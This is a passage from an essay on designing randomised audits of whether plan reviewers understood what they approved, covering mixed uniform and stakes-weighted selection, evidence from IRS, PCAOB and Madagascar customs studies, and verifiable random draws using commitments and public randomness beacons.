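| 100% | 68% | 31 | 62.5 hours |

The last column supports a mix over either pure rule, because each pure rule deters one class of plan so weakly that only a severe penalty would deter all three classes. With a uniform share between a quarter and three quarters, a penalty of about two working days is enough. A blameless scheme imposes much less than that, five and a half hours of remedial work, so it would have to rely on embarrassment for the remaining deterrence.

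For some purposes, 25% of the budget is too little. It provides ten uniform audits per quarter, so the organisation needs a year to collect the 40 that can begin to show whether an improvement is real or reviewers have just learned what triggers a flag. If it needs an answer sooner, it can raise the uniform share for a quarter or two and then lower it again. The estimates remain valid as long as the auditors record the selection probability that applied to each approval.

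### Why a uniform share limits the correction weights

The statistician Tim Hesterberg proposed the same remedy in 1995 for a problem in computer simulation. To estimate the average effect of rare events, such as power grid failures, a program can simulate the important cases more often than they occur and give each a smaller weight. But if the program almost never simulates a case that turns out to matter, that case gets an enormous weight and ruins the estimate when it does come up. Hesterberg's defensive mixture draws a fixed share of cases from their ordinary distribution, which limits how large the weights can get.

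The uniform share, u, gives every approval at least a u × 0.04 probability of being audited, so no correction weight can exceed 25/u. If a quarter of the audits are selected uniformly, the maximum is 100. Routine plans have a weight of 73 because the stakes-weighted part also gives them a little probability.

The ceiling holds however wrong the stakes ratings are. In the earlier case, five high-stakes plans were rated 1, and the reviewer misunderstood one of them. If auditors find that failure under pure stakes weighting, it adds about 19,300 units to their estimate of exposure, when the true total is 1,285. With a uniform share of a quarter, it adds 7,200, which is still a bad error. The uniform share does less to help auditors find such a failure. They would find one about once in 18 years, compared with once in 48 under pure stakes weighting and once in six under uniform selection. Better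 ratings would help far more than a larger uniform share.

Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès take a similar precaution in a method they call active statistical inference. A machine-learning model predicts the result for every case, and experts check some of them, mostly those where the model is unsure. Zrnic and Candès then use inverse-probability weighting to correct the predictions for the errors the experts found. They mix their selection rule with a uniform one because a model can be confident and wrong.

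Comprehension auditors could also use predictions in this way, but the gain would be small. In the example, even predictions that gave the exact failure rate of each class would reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by only about 6%, because knowing that 5% of routine approvals are failures doesn't show which ones are. The method becomes valuable when predictions can distinguish failures from other approvals in the same class, which would take a much better score than any now available.

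### Weighting by the square root of risk

An organisation can flatten the risk weights instead of adding a uniform share. William Press, a computational scientist, argued for this in a 2009 analysis of airport security. Suppose one traveller among many is dangerous, and officials know roughly how suspicious each traveller is but don't remember whom they have cleared. If they screen people in proportion to suspicion, they need as many screenings on average to find the dangerous traveller as they would by choosing uniformly, because they keep rescreening innocent people who look suspicious. The best rule is to screen in proportion to the square root of suspicion.

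The argument also applies to reviewers with persistent habits. Suppose that each of the 70 failures recurs every quarter, with the same reviewer misunderstanding the same kind of plan, until an audit stops it. Auditors then take an average of 1/p quarters to reach an approval with audit probability p. If f is the chance of failure, the exposure accumulated by then averages s × f / p. A small increase in p reduces this by an amount proportional to s × f / p². The auditors minimise total exposure when that reduction is equal for every approval, which happens when p is proportional to √(s × f).

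| Audit probability | High-stakes | Medium | Routine | Exposure found in one quarter | Exposure built up before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4% | 4% | 4% | 51 | 32,100 |
| Proportional to s × f | 62% | 3.1% | 0.16% | 630 | 32,100 |
| Proportional to stakes | 49% | 4.9% | 0.49% | 500 | 14,400 |
| Proportional to √s | 20% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 217 | 10,700 |
| Quarter uniform, rest by stakes | 38% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 388 | 10,600 |
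| Proportional to √(s × f) | 28% | 6.3% | 1.4% | 300 | 9,900 |

Selecting plans in exact proportion to expected exposure finds the most in one quarter, but over the long run it does no better than uniform selection, as Press found for screening travellers. Because it rarely selects routine and medium plans, small problems in them go undetected for years.

The organisation can't use the best rule directly, because it doesn't know f. But weighting by the square root of stakes and reserving 25% of the budget for a uniform draw both come within 8% of that rule. Reserving the uniform share also finds much more exposure each quarter than square-root weighting does. Press's argument is therefore a good reason to soften steep weights, but not necessarily by taking square roots.

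The argument is weaker if most failures are isolated mistakes, because the exposure found in one quarter is then what matters, and square-root weighting gives up more than half of it. However, Press's assumption that officials have no memory fits comprehension audits fairly well. A reviewer who passes today can skim another plan tomorrow, so auditors can never exclude anyone from future audits.

### A test on American tax returns

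The most thorough test of mixed designs on real audits comes from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has long used two separate samples. One is a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, which examiners check almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. The other consists of returns whose risk scores suggest that the taxpayer is likely to owe more. The IRS does not use results from the second sample to make the estimate or improve the score.

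Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one selection could serve both purposes. They took the IRS's random-sample audits from 2006 to 2014, whose outcomes were already known, and treated the audited taxpayers as the entire population. For each year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to "audit" without access to their outcomes. It received the results a year later and used them to improve its predictions. Every method they tested began with two years of random selection, and they repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data.

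The greedy method chose the 600 returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another method chose 10% of its returns at random and the rest greedily. Henderson and colleagues also designed a method called adaptive bin sampling. The two versions with the best results used 480 of the 600 audits on the returns with the highest predictions. They then sorted returns into groups by predicted risk and drew the other 120 at random, favouring the riskier groups but giving every group a minimum chance. Because the selection probabilities are known, the method can use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

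| Method | Unpaid tax found over nine years | Bias of the yearly estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
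| Adaptive bin sampling, version 1 | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, version 2 | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

All the focused methods found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. They differ much more in how well they estimate average underpayment. The greedy method's estimate was off by 16% on average, because its model had learned mostly from returns that looked bad. Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all of this bias, but its estimates varied far more from one run to the next. (Random selection is unbiased in theory, and its 1.5% reflects the limited number of runs.)

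For a single year's estimate, adaptive bin sampling had a typical error, counting both bias and variation, of 27% or 34% depending on the version, compared with 22% for greedy selection. The smallest error was 10.5%, from 10% random selection combined with a model's predictions. A fully random sample had an error of 13%. Henderson and colleagues still reject estimates with no guarantee against bias, because US agencies need statistically valid figures for policy. Their preference makes sense for a figure that an agency tracks over many years, since random errors average out and a bias does not. An organisation that needs one good estimate this year might choose differently if it had enough data for a reliable model, but 40 audits a quarter would not provide enough.

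The simulation also supports using every result in the estimate. When the researchers based the estimate only on the random share, raising that share from 10% to 40% cut the estimate's standard deviation from 37% to 21%, but it also cut the tax found from $41.3 million to $33.1 million. The second version of adaptive bin sampling was nearly as precise and found over $7 million more.

These results do not show how much randomness a real programme needs, because the taxpayers in the simulation had filed their returns years earlier and could not adapt to the algorithm. This most favours a method that uses 80% of its audits on the highest predictions, since real taxpayers might learn what the model flags. Henderson and colleagues left deterrence out of their analysis, though they point out that it requires some randomness. They also assumed that every audit costs the same.

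### The IRS pilot

The IRS has since begun to use AI to choose its research sample. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes a pilot meant to make the sample more efficient and better at revealing unpaid tax. The pilot uses risk levels, as adaptive bin sampling does, but Henderson and colleagues had said the IRS would not use any of their models directly.

GAO found that the IRS had not fully documented how its models worked. By August 2025 the IRS had recorded which models it had considered, how it set the risk levels and when it should update them, but two important tasks were unfinished. It had put work on a process for validating the models on hold because of competing priorities, and its plan for comparing the new sampling method with the old one was incomplete.

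Between January and May 2025, the IRS research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials warned that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency would conduct fewer audits and might not have enough results to train new models or update old ones. A comprehension audit programme could likewise lose the staff and audit results it needs to maintain a risk score. A uniform draw needs only a complete list of approvals and a random number generator.

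IRS examiners miss a lot of unpaid tax even in a random sample. The agency's statistical adjustment for what they overlook raised its estimate of underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If comprehension auditors overlook failures on a similar scale, the resulting error will be much larger than any difference between a 10% and a 25% uniform share.

### How the US audit regulator mixes its selections

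The PCAOB also combines risk-based and random selection when it chooses which audits to inspect. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the firms it inspects cannot influence its choices. It selects some audits at random to make inspections less predictable, and it warns that the audits it selects do not represent all of a firm's audits. Some inspections have no random part. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young Limited Corp* (2026), which covers a firm much smaller than KPMG, inspectors examined only three audits and used a risk-based method to choose them.

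The PCAOB publishes the exact mix for the four largest firms in *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP*, *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (all 2026). In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each firm. They chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" that studies emerging topics chose the other four. The mix in 2024 was the same, except that Deloitte had one fewer target-team selection.

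The four reports also state how many of the seriously deficient audits, in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, came from risk-based selection. Adding the four firms' counts together gives the following rates.

| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based selections | Deficient among random and target-team selections | Deficient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 26% |
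| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 20% |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 8% |

Over the three years, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they chose by risk and 10% of the others. Risk-based selection therefore seems to work. The comparison is imperfect because the PCAOB does not separate random selections from those of the target team. Inspectors also review only parts of each audit and usually concentrate on the difficult parts, even in audits they chose at random.

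The overall rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, which attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), by the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer, puts the odds of a change this large arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer doubts that all four firms improved so much at once. He thinks the regulator, with a mostly new board and a smaller budget, may have become more lenient or removed findings before publication, though he admits that this is speculation. He also asks whether it has changed how it selects audits.

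The published mix partly answers that last question. The PCAOB's overall deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to about 8% in 2025. The 2024 audits it had not chosen by risk had a rate of 8%, so if it had stopped choosing audits by risk in 2025, the overall rate would have fallen by almost the same amount without any improvement by the firms. We can rule this out because the PCAOB also disclosed that it made 48 risk-based selections at each firm in both years.

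Other explanations are possible. The PCAOB keeps its risk criteria confidential, and it could have made the same number of risk-based selections with criteria that were worse at identifying weak audits. A large enough random sample would reveal this, because its deficiency rate would stay the same while the rate among risk-based selections fell. The rate outside the risk-based group did fall, from 5 in 63 to 1 in 64, which suggests that weaker criteria are not the only cause. But chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 10% of the time. Twelve random selections per firm are enough to stop firms from predicting which audits will be selected, but too few to measure such a change.

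No selection rule could show whether the firms had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient, since both would lower the deficiency rate in every group. A comprehension programme will have the same problem whenever its failure rate falls. To check whether its standard has changed, the organisation could record its audit meetings and have current auditors grade a few old recordings without seeing the original verdicts. If they pass reviewers whom earlier auditors failed, the standard has probably loosened.

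## Who makes the draw, when, and how it can be checked

A random draw protects an audit programme only if nobody can steer it or learn the result too early. Suppose the invented organisation selects a quarter of its audits uniformly and the rest by stakes, and its audit manager wants to keep ten particular high-stakes approvals from being audited. A fair draw would miss all ten about once in 110 tries. The manager could rerun the draw until that happened, which would take a computer less than a second, and the final list would look as random as any other.

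*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 residence visas a year. The lottery's software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw to check it, even with all the code and data. Kroll and colleagues propose methods for outsiders to verify such a draw afterwards, and these methods also suit audit selection.

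### The draw in six steps

1. Before the quarter begins, the auditors settle the selection rule and a secret number, and publish a commitment to each.
2. When a reviewer approves a plan, the system enters the approval, its risk score and its audit probability in a log that nobody can edit.
3. A public service then issues a new random number.
4. Software combines the public number, the secret number and the approval's reference number into a value between 0 and 1. If the value is below the audit probability, the approval gets an audit.
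5. The auditors prepare without telling the reviewer, then call the meeting at short notice.
6. They record what became of every selected approval, including any audit that never took place.

If the value is 0.21, a high-stakes plan with an audit probability of 37.6% gets an audit, and a routine plan with a probability of 1.4% does not. The log has to keep these probabilities because scores can change later, for instance when a plan turns out to affect more systems than expected, and the correction weight must use the probability at the time of the draw.

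### Commitments and public random numbers

To commit to a rule without revealing it, the auditors put the file containing the rule through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The auditors add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because a reviewer could otherwise guess a simple rule and test the guess against the published string. When the auditors later release the file, anyone can apply the formula and check that the strings match. The auditors could still refuse to release the file, but everyone would see that they had refused.

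The public random number has to come from a source that neither auditors nor reviewers control. A consortium called the League of Entropy runs one such source, drand. Each member's computer produces part of a digital signature, and the parts yield a random number once enough members have contributed. According to drand, no member can predict or bias the result, and anyone can verify it. One of its networks has issued a new number every three seconds since August 2023 (drand, 2023). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a prototype that issues a number every minute (*Interoperable Randomness Beacons*). Each NIST number carries a time stamp and is linked to the one before, so even NIST could not alter an old number unnoticed.

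The rule must specify which public number counts, such as the first one issued after the log entry. Drand issues 20 numbers a minute, and someone who could choose any of those 20 could almost certainly find one that would not select a given approval. An outside party should also receive a commitment to each log entry before the public number appears. Otherwise, someone could try different reference numbers or approval times until the approval was not selected.

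If the draw relied on a public number alone, a reviewer who knew the rule could calculate within seconds whether an approval had been selected, and could study the plan while the auditors were still preparing. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) explains how airport security could avoid this problem by adding a secret number. In the morning, officials commit to the secret number, then roll dice in public. The sum of the two numbers, together with a traveller's name, determines whether officials search that traveller. In the evening, they reveal the secret number so that travellers can check the results.

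Auditors choose a secret number before the public random number is drawn, and the two together determine which approvals are audited, so reviewers cannot predict the selection and auditors cannot control it. But if one public number is used for the whole day, a corrupt auditor who knows both numbers could tell an accomplice which approvals will escape audit. Drawing a new public number after each approval prevents this, because even an auditor who knows the secret number cannot foresee the result before the reviewer approves the plan. An insider can still leak the list after the draw, as happened with inspections of KPMG's audits, so as few people as possible should have access to it.

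### Drawing after approval and auditing before execution

Making the draw after the review is over prevents knowledge of it from changing how the reviewer reads. Making it earlier, when the planner submits a plan, would let auditors prepare during the review, but a reviewer who learned of the audit would read that plan carefully, and the audit would measure a level of care that other plans do not get. An early draw also could not use signs of inattention, such as reading time, which are not available until the review is over.

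If the draw follows approval, an audit before execution delays the plan by two or three working days, which can reveal the audit to the reviewer. The organisation could prevent this by making all 50 high-stakes plans wait three working days between approval and execution, so that reviewers couldn't infer an audit from the delay. In the mixed design, about 19 of the 50 would be audited during the wait, and the other 31 would wait only to conceal which ones had been selected. Medium and routine plans could start immediately, and auditors would examine their reviewers afterwards.

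Some high-stakes plans, such as an urgent repair to a failing system, cannot wait three days. The organisation should let these start at once but keep them in the draw, and carry out any audit after execution. If an "urgent" label removed a plan from the draw, reviewers and planners would soon label many more plans urgent to avoid audits.

### Random assignment at a port in Madagascar

The best evidence on how people corrupt a random procedure comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Importers there use brokers to file customs declarations. Under the official rules, an IT system assigns each declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest pending cases. An inspector's workload and speed affect how many cases they get, but no broker should get a particular inspector unusually often. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 45,058 declarations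 filed between January 2015 and November 2017.

Under random assignment, an inspector who handles 6% of all declarations in a half-year should also handle about 6% of each broker's declarations. Chalendard and colleagues simulated the assignments thousands of times to see how far these shares could vary by chance, and flagged only inspector-broker pairs that occurred far more often than chance allowed. In a typical half-year they flagged 23 of 690 pairs, and those 23 accounted for 10.3% of declarations.

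The flagged declarations tended to carry higher tax rates and risk scores, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that, without the manipulation, these declarations would have brought in 26% more tax on average and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher. They observed no bribes, but innocent explanations such as shift patterns and specialisation did not account for the results. Two inspectors were typically responsible for more than half of the losses. This did not show in ordinary performance figures, because inspectors with many flagged cases received the most valuable declarations and so collected more tax per case than their colleagues.

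After seeing early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors, suspended the head of the IT department and handed the assignments to an outside company, GasyNet. Suspicious pairings almost disappeared when GasyNet took over in November 2017, but they returned about four months later. IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic notifications of new declarations to GasyNet, so declarations filed while they were off never entered its draw. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%. GasyNet identified these by comparing its own list each day with the list of declarations that had cleared customs. The declarations that GasyNet did assign had hardly any suspicious pairings.

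GasyNet's draw was sound but used an incomplete list. Commitments and public random numbers would not have helped, because they can only show that a draw from a given list was fair. As GasyNet did with its list, a comprehension programme can check its approval log against an independent record, such as the log of plans that software agents have executed. Better still, the agents could refuse to run any plan that is not in the approval log.

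The organisation should also assign auditors to cases at random, excluding anyone who worked on the plan. It could not rely on the statistical test used in Toamasina to catch manipulation. If two pairs of auditors share the work and a reviewer has six audits in a year, the same pair will conduct all six about 3% of the time by chance. Among 25 reviewers, that would happen to nearly one a year.

### Swaps, postponements and dropped cases

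A fair draw from a complete list still gives a misleading failure rate if some of the selected audits do not take place. Under the screening rule of Bodkin and colleagues, auditors can drop cases that did not come from a random or stratified sample, and those cases get no verdict. If the organisation draws ten audits uniformly at random and 30 separately by stakes, auditors could drop any of the 30. If it makes a single draw with mixed probabilities, chance plays a part in every selection, so auditors should have to carry out all 40.

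The table shows how different kinds of interference would change the measured failure rate in a large uniform sample. The true rate is 7%, and the proportions are assumed.

| What happens to the selected approvals | Failure rate in completed audits |
|---|---|
| Every audit goes ahead | 7.0% |
| Auditors drop half of the sound approvals and a tenth of the failures because the reviewers seem to have understood | 11.9% |
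| Reviewers who did not understand the plan postpone half of their audits indefinitely, and other reviewers postpone a tenth | 4.0% |
| Reviewers who did not understand the plan manage, half of the time, to swap it for one they understood | 3.5% |

The organisation will look worse than it is if auditors screen out good cases, and better than it is if reviewers avoid audits. Unequal audit probabilities make this problem more serious. In the mixed design, one routine failure adds 7.3 percentage points to that quarter's estimated failure rate, so dropping that audit could halve the reported rate.

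It is easy to forbid swapping a selected plan for another. If a manager says a selected plan is a bad example because it was unusual or the reviewer was new, the audit should still go ahead, since unusual plans and new reviewers are part of what the organisation wants to measure. Workload limits need more care. Bodkin and colleagues reasonably suggest capping the time any one unit has to spend on audits, but a unit that reached its cap would know it would not be audited for the rest of the period. The organisation could instead lower that unit's audit probabilities in advance and record the lower figures.

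### Reviewers who do not attend

When a meeting does not take place in time, the "Unable to Assess" status puts the work on hold until it does. This removes most of the benefit reviewers get from missing the meeting when other work depends on the plan, but it gives them little reason to attend when the plan is routine and has already finished. In those cases, the organisation could suspend the reviewer's right to approve new plans until the meeting. The suspension would not imply any judgement of the reviewer's understanding, and it would not affect someone who is ill or on leave, since they would not be approving plans anyway.

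A missed audit is not a failure, but leaving it out of the calculation can bias the failure rate. Suppose 40 uniform audits are due, 36 take place and three of those end in failure. Ignoring the missing four gives a rate of 8.3%. If all four reviewers had understood their plans, the rate would be 7.5%, and if none had, it would be 17.5%. The organisation should report both limits. Making sure audits take place is worth a good deal of effort, because just four missing ones create a range of ten percentage points before any allowance for sampling error.

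Late meetings are a milder version of the same problem, because a reviewer who attends three weeks late has had time to study. Bodkin and colleagues want programmes to report the typical delay between request and meeting, the delay that only 5% of cases exceed, and the share of cases that ended with a screening report. If delays grow while the failure rate falls, some of the improvement may come from last-minute study.

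### Expert judgement and binding draws

Auditors who read logs all day notice things that no score includes, such as one reviewer's comments always repeating the planner's summary. In the Senegalese tax experiment, audits chosen by inspectors detected more evasion than audits chosen by an algorithm. A programme that ignored what its auditors notice would waste some of their expertise.

But auditors with a free choice are also open to pressure. Bodkin and colleagues point out that internal auditors may feel pushed not to report problems before a scheduled release, and that external auditors may depend on the company for income or access. The easiest way for them to avoid a difficult finding is not to select the case. A binding draw protects them from this pressure, because an auditor who has to question the head of engineering can truthfully say that the case was chosen at random. Toamasina's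 port manager also had discretion to reassign declarations when an inspector was absent. Reassignment was much more likely when the system had first chosen an inspector who did not have a suspicious number of cases with that broker, a pattern that absences would not explain.

A reasonable compromise is to reserve a few audits, say four of the 40, for approvals that the auditors choose freely from those not drawn. These choices don't replace any approval that was drawn, and the auditors report them separately. Drawing 36 approvals instead of 40 increases the margin of error of the estimated failure rate by only about 5%.

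The organisation can then test whether its auditors' judgement helps them find failures. Four high-stakes approvals picked at random each quarter would reveal 0.8 failures on average, so the auditors' own picks should reveal more. If judgement doubled the chance of finding a failure, it would take about two years of results to show this with reasonable confidence. Until then, the case for a larger allowance depends on the auditors' own claim that their judgement helps.

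### The unpredictability requirement in auditing standards

*ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on financial auditors' responsibilities for detecting fraud, says that auditors "shall incorporate an element of unpredictability" in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which issued the standard, explains that people who know the usual procedures may be better able to conceal fraud. The revised standard applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

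The standard's examples include visiting locations unannounced, changing the sampling method and testing items the auditor had considered too small to matter. The last example resembles giving routine plans a real chance of a deep audit. The standard covers how auditors examine things as well as what they examine, which supports varying the questions from one comprehension audit to the next.

However, unpredictable selection need not be random. The standard leaves the amount of unpredictability to professional judgement, and an auditor can comply by visiting a warehouse the client doesn't expect. That may keep the client alert, but it gives no item a known probability of selection, so an organisation that wants to measure its failure rate needs a stricter rule than this standard.

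### What the organisation can publish

Besides its stakes weights and minimum audit probability, the organisation can safely publish the number of approvals and audits in each class, the failure rates, and the number of audits that did not take place. It can also publish past selections by reference number, so that reviewers can check their own approvals. When each approval has its own independent draw, past selections don't help anyone predict future ones. The organisation should publish verdicts only as totals, because with 40 audits among 25 reviewers, colleagues could easily work out who had failed.

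If some signs of inattention are still confidential, the organisation can publish a cryptographic commitment to them. Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could show that the announced selections came from applying the committed rule to the committed scores, without revealing either. For an organisation with 1,000 approvals a quarter, it is probably simpler for the staff representative who inspects the confidential rule to rerun the draws as well.

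Future and pending selections must stay secret, so the auditors must also protect the secret number. Anyone who has it can combine it with the public numbers to work out which approvals are awaiting an audit. If the auditors commit to a new secret number each week, they can reveal it once they have notified everyone selected that week, and a leaked number exposes only that week's selections.
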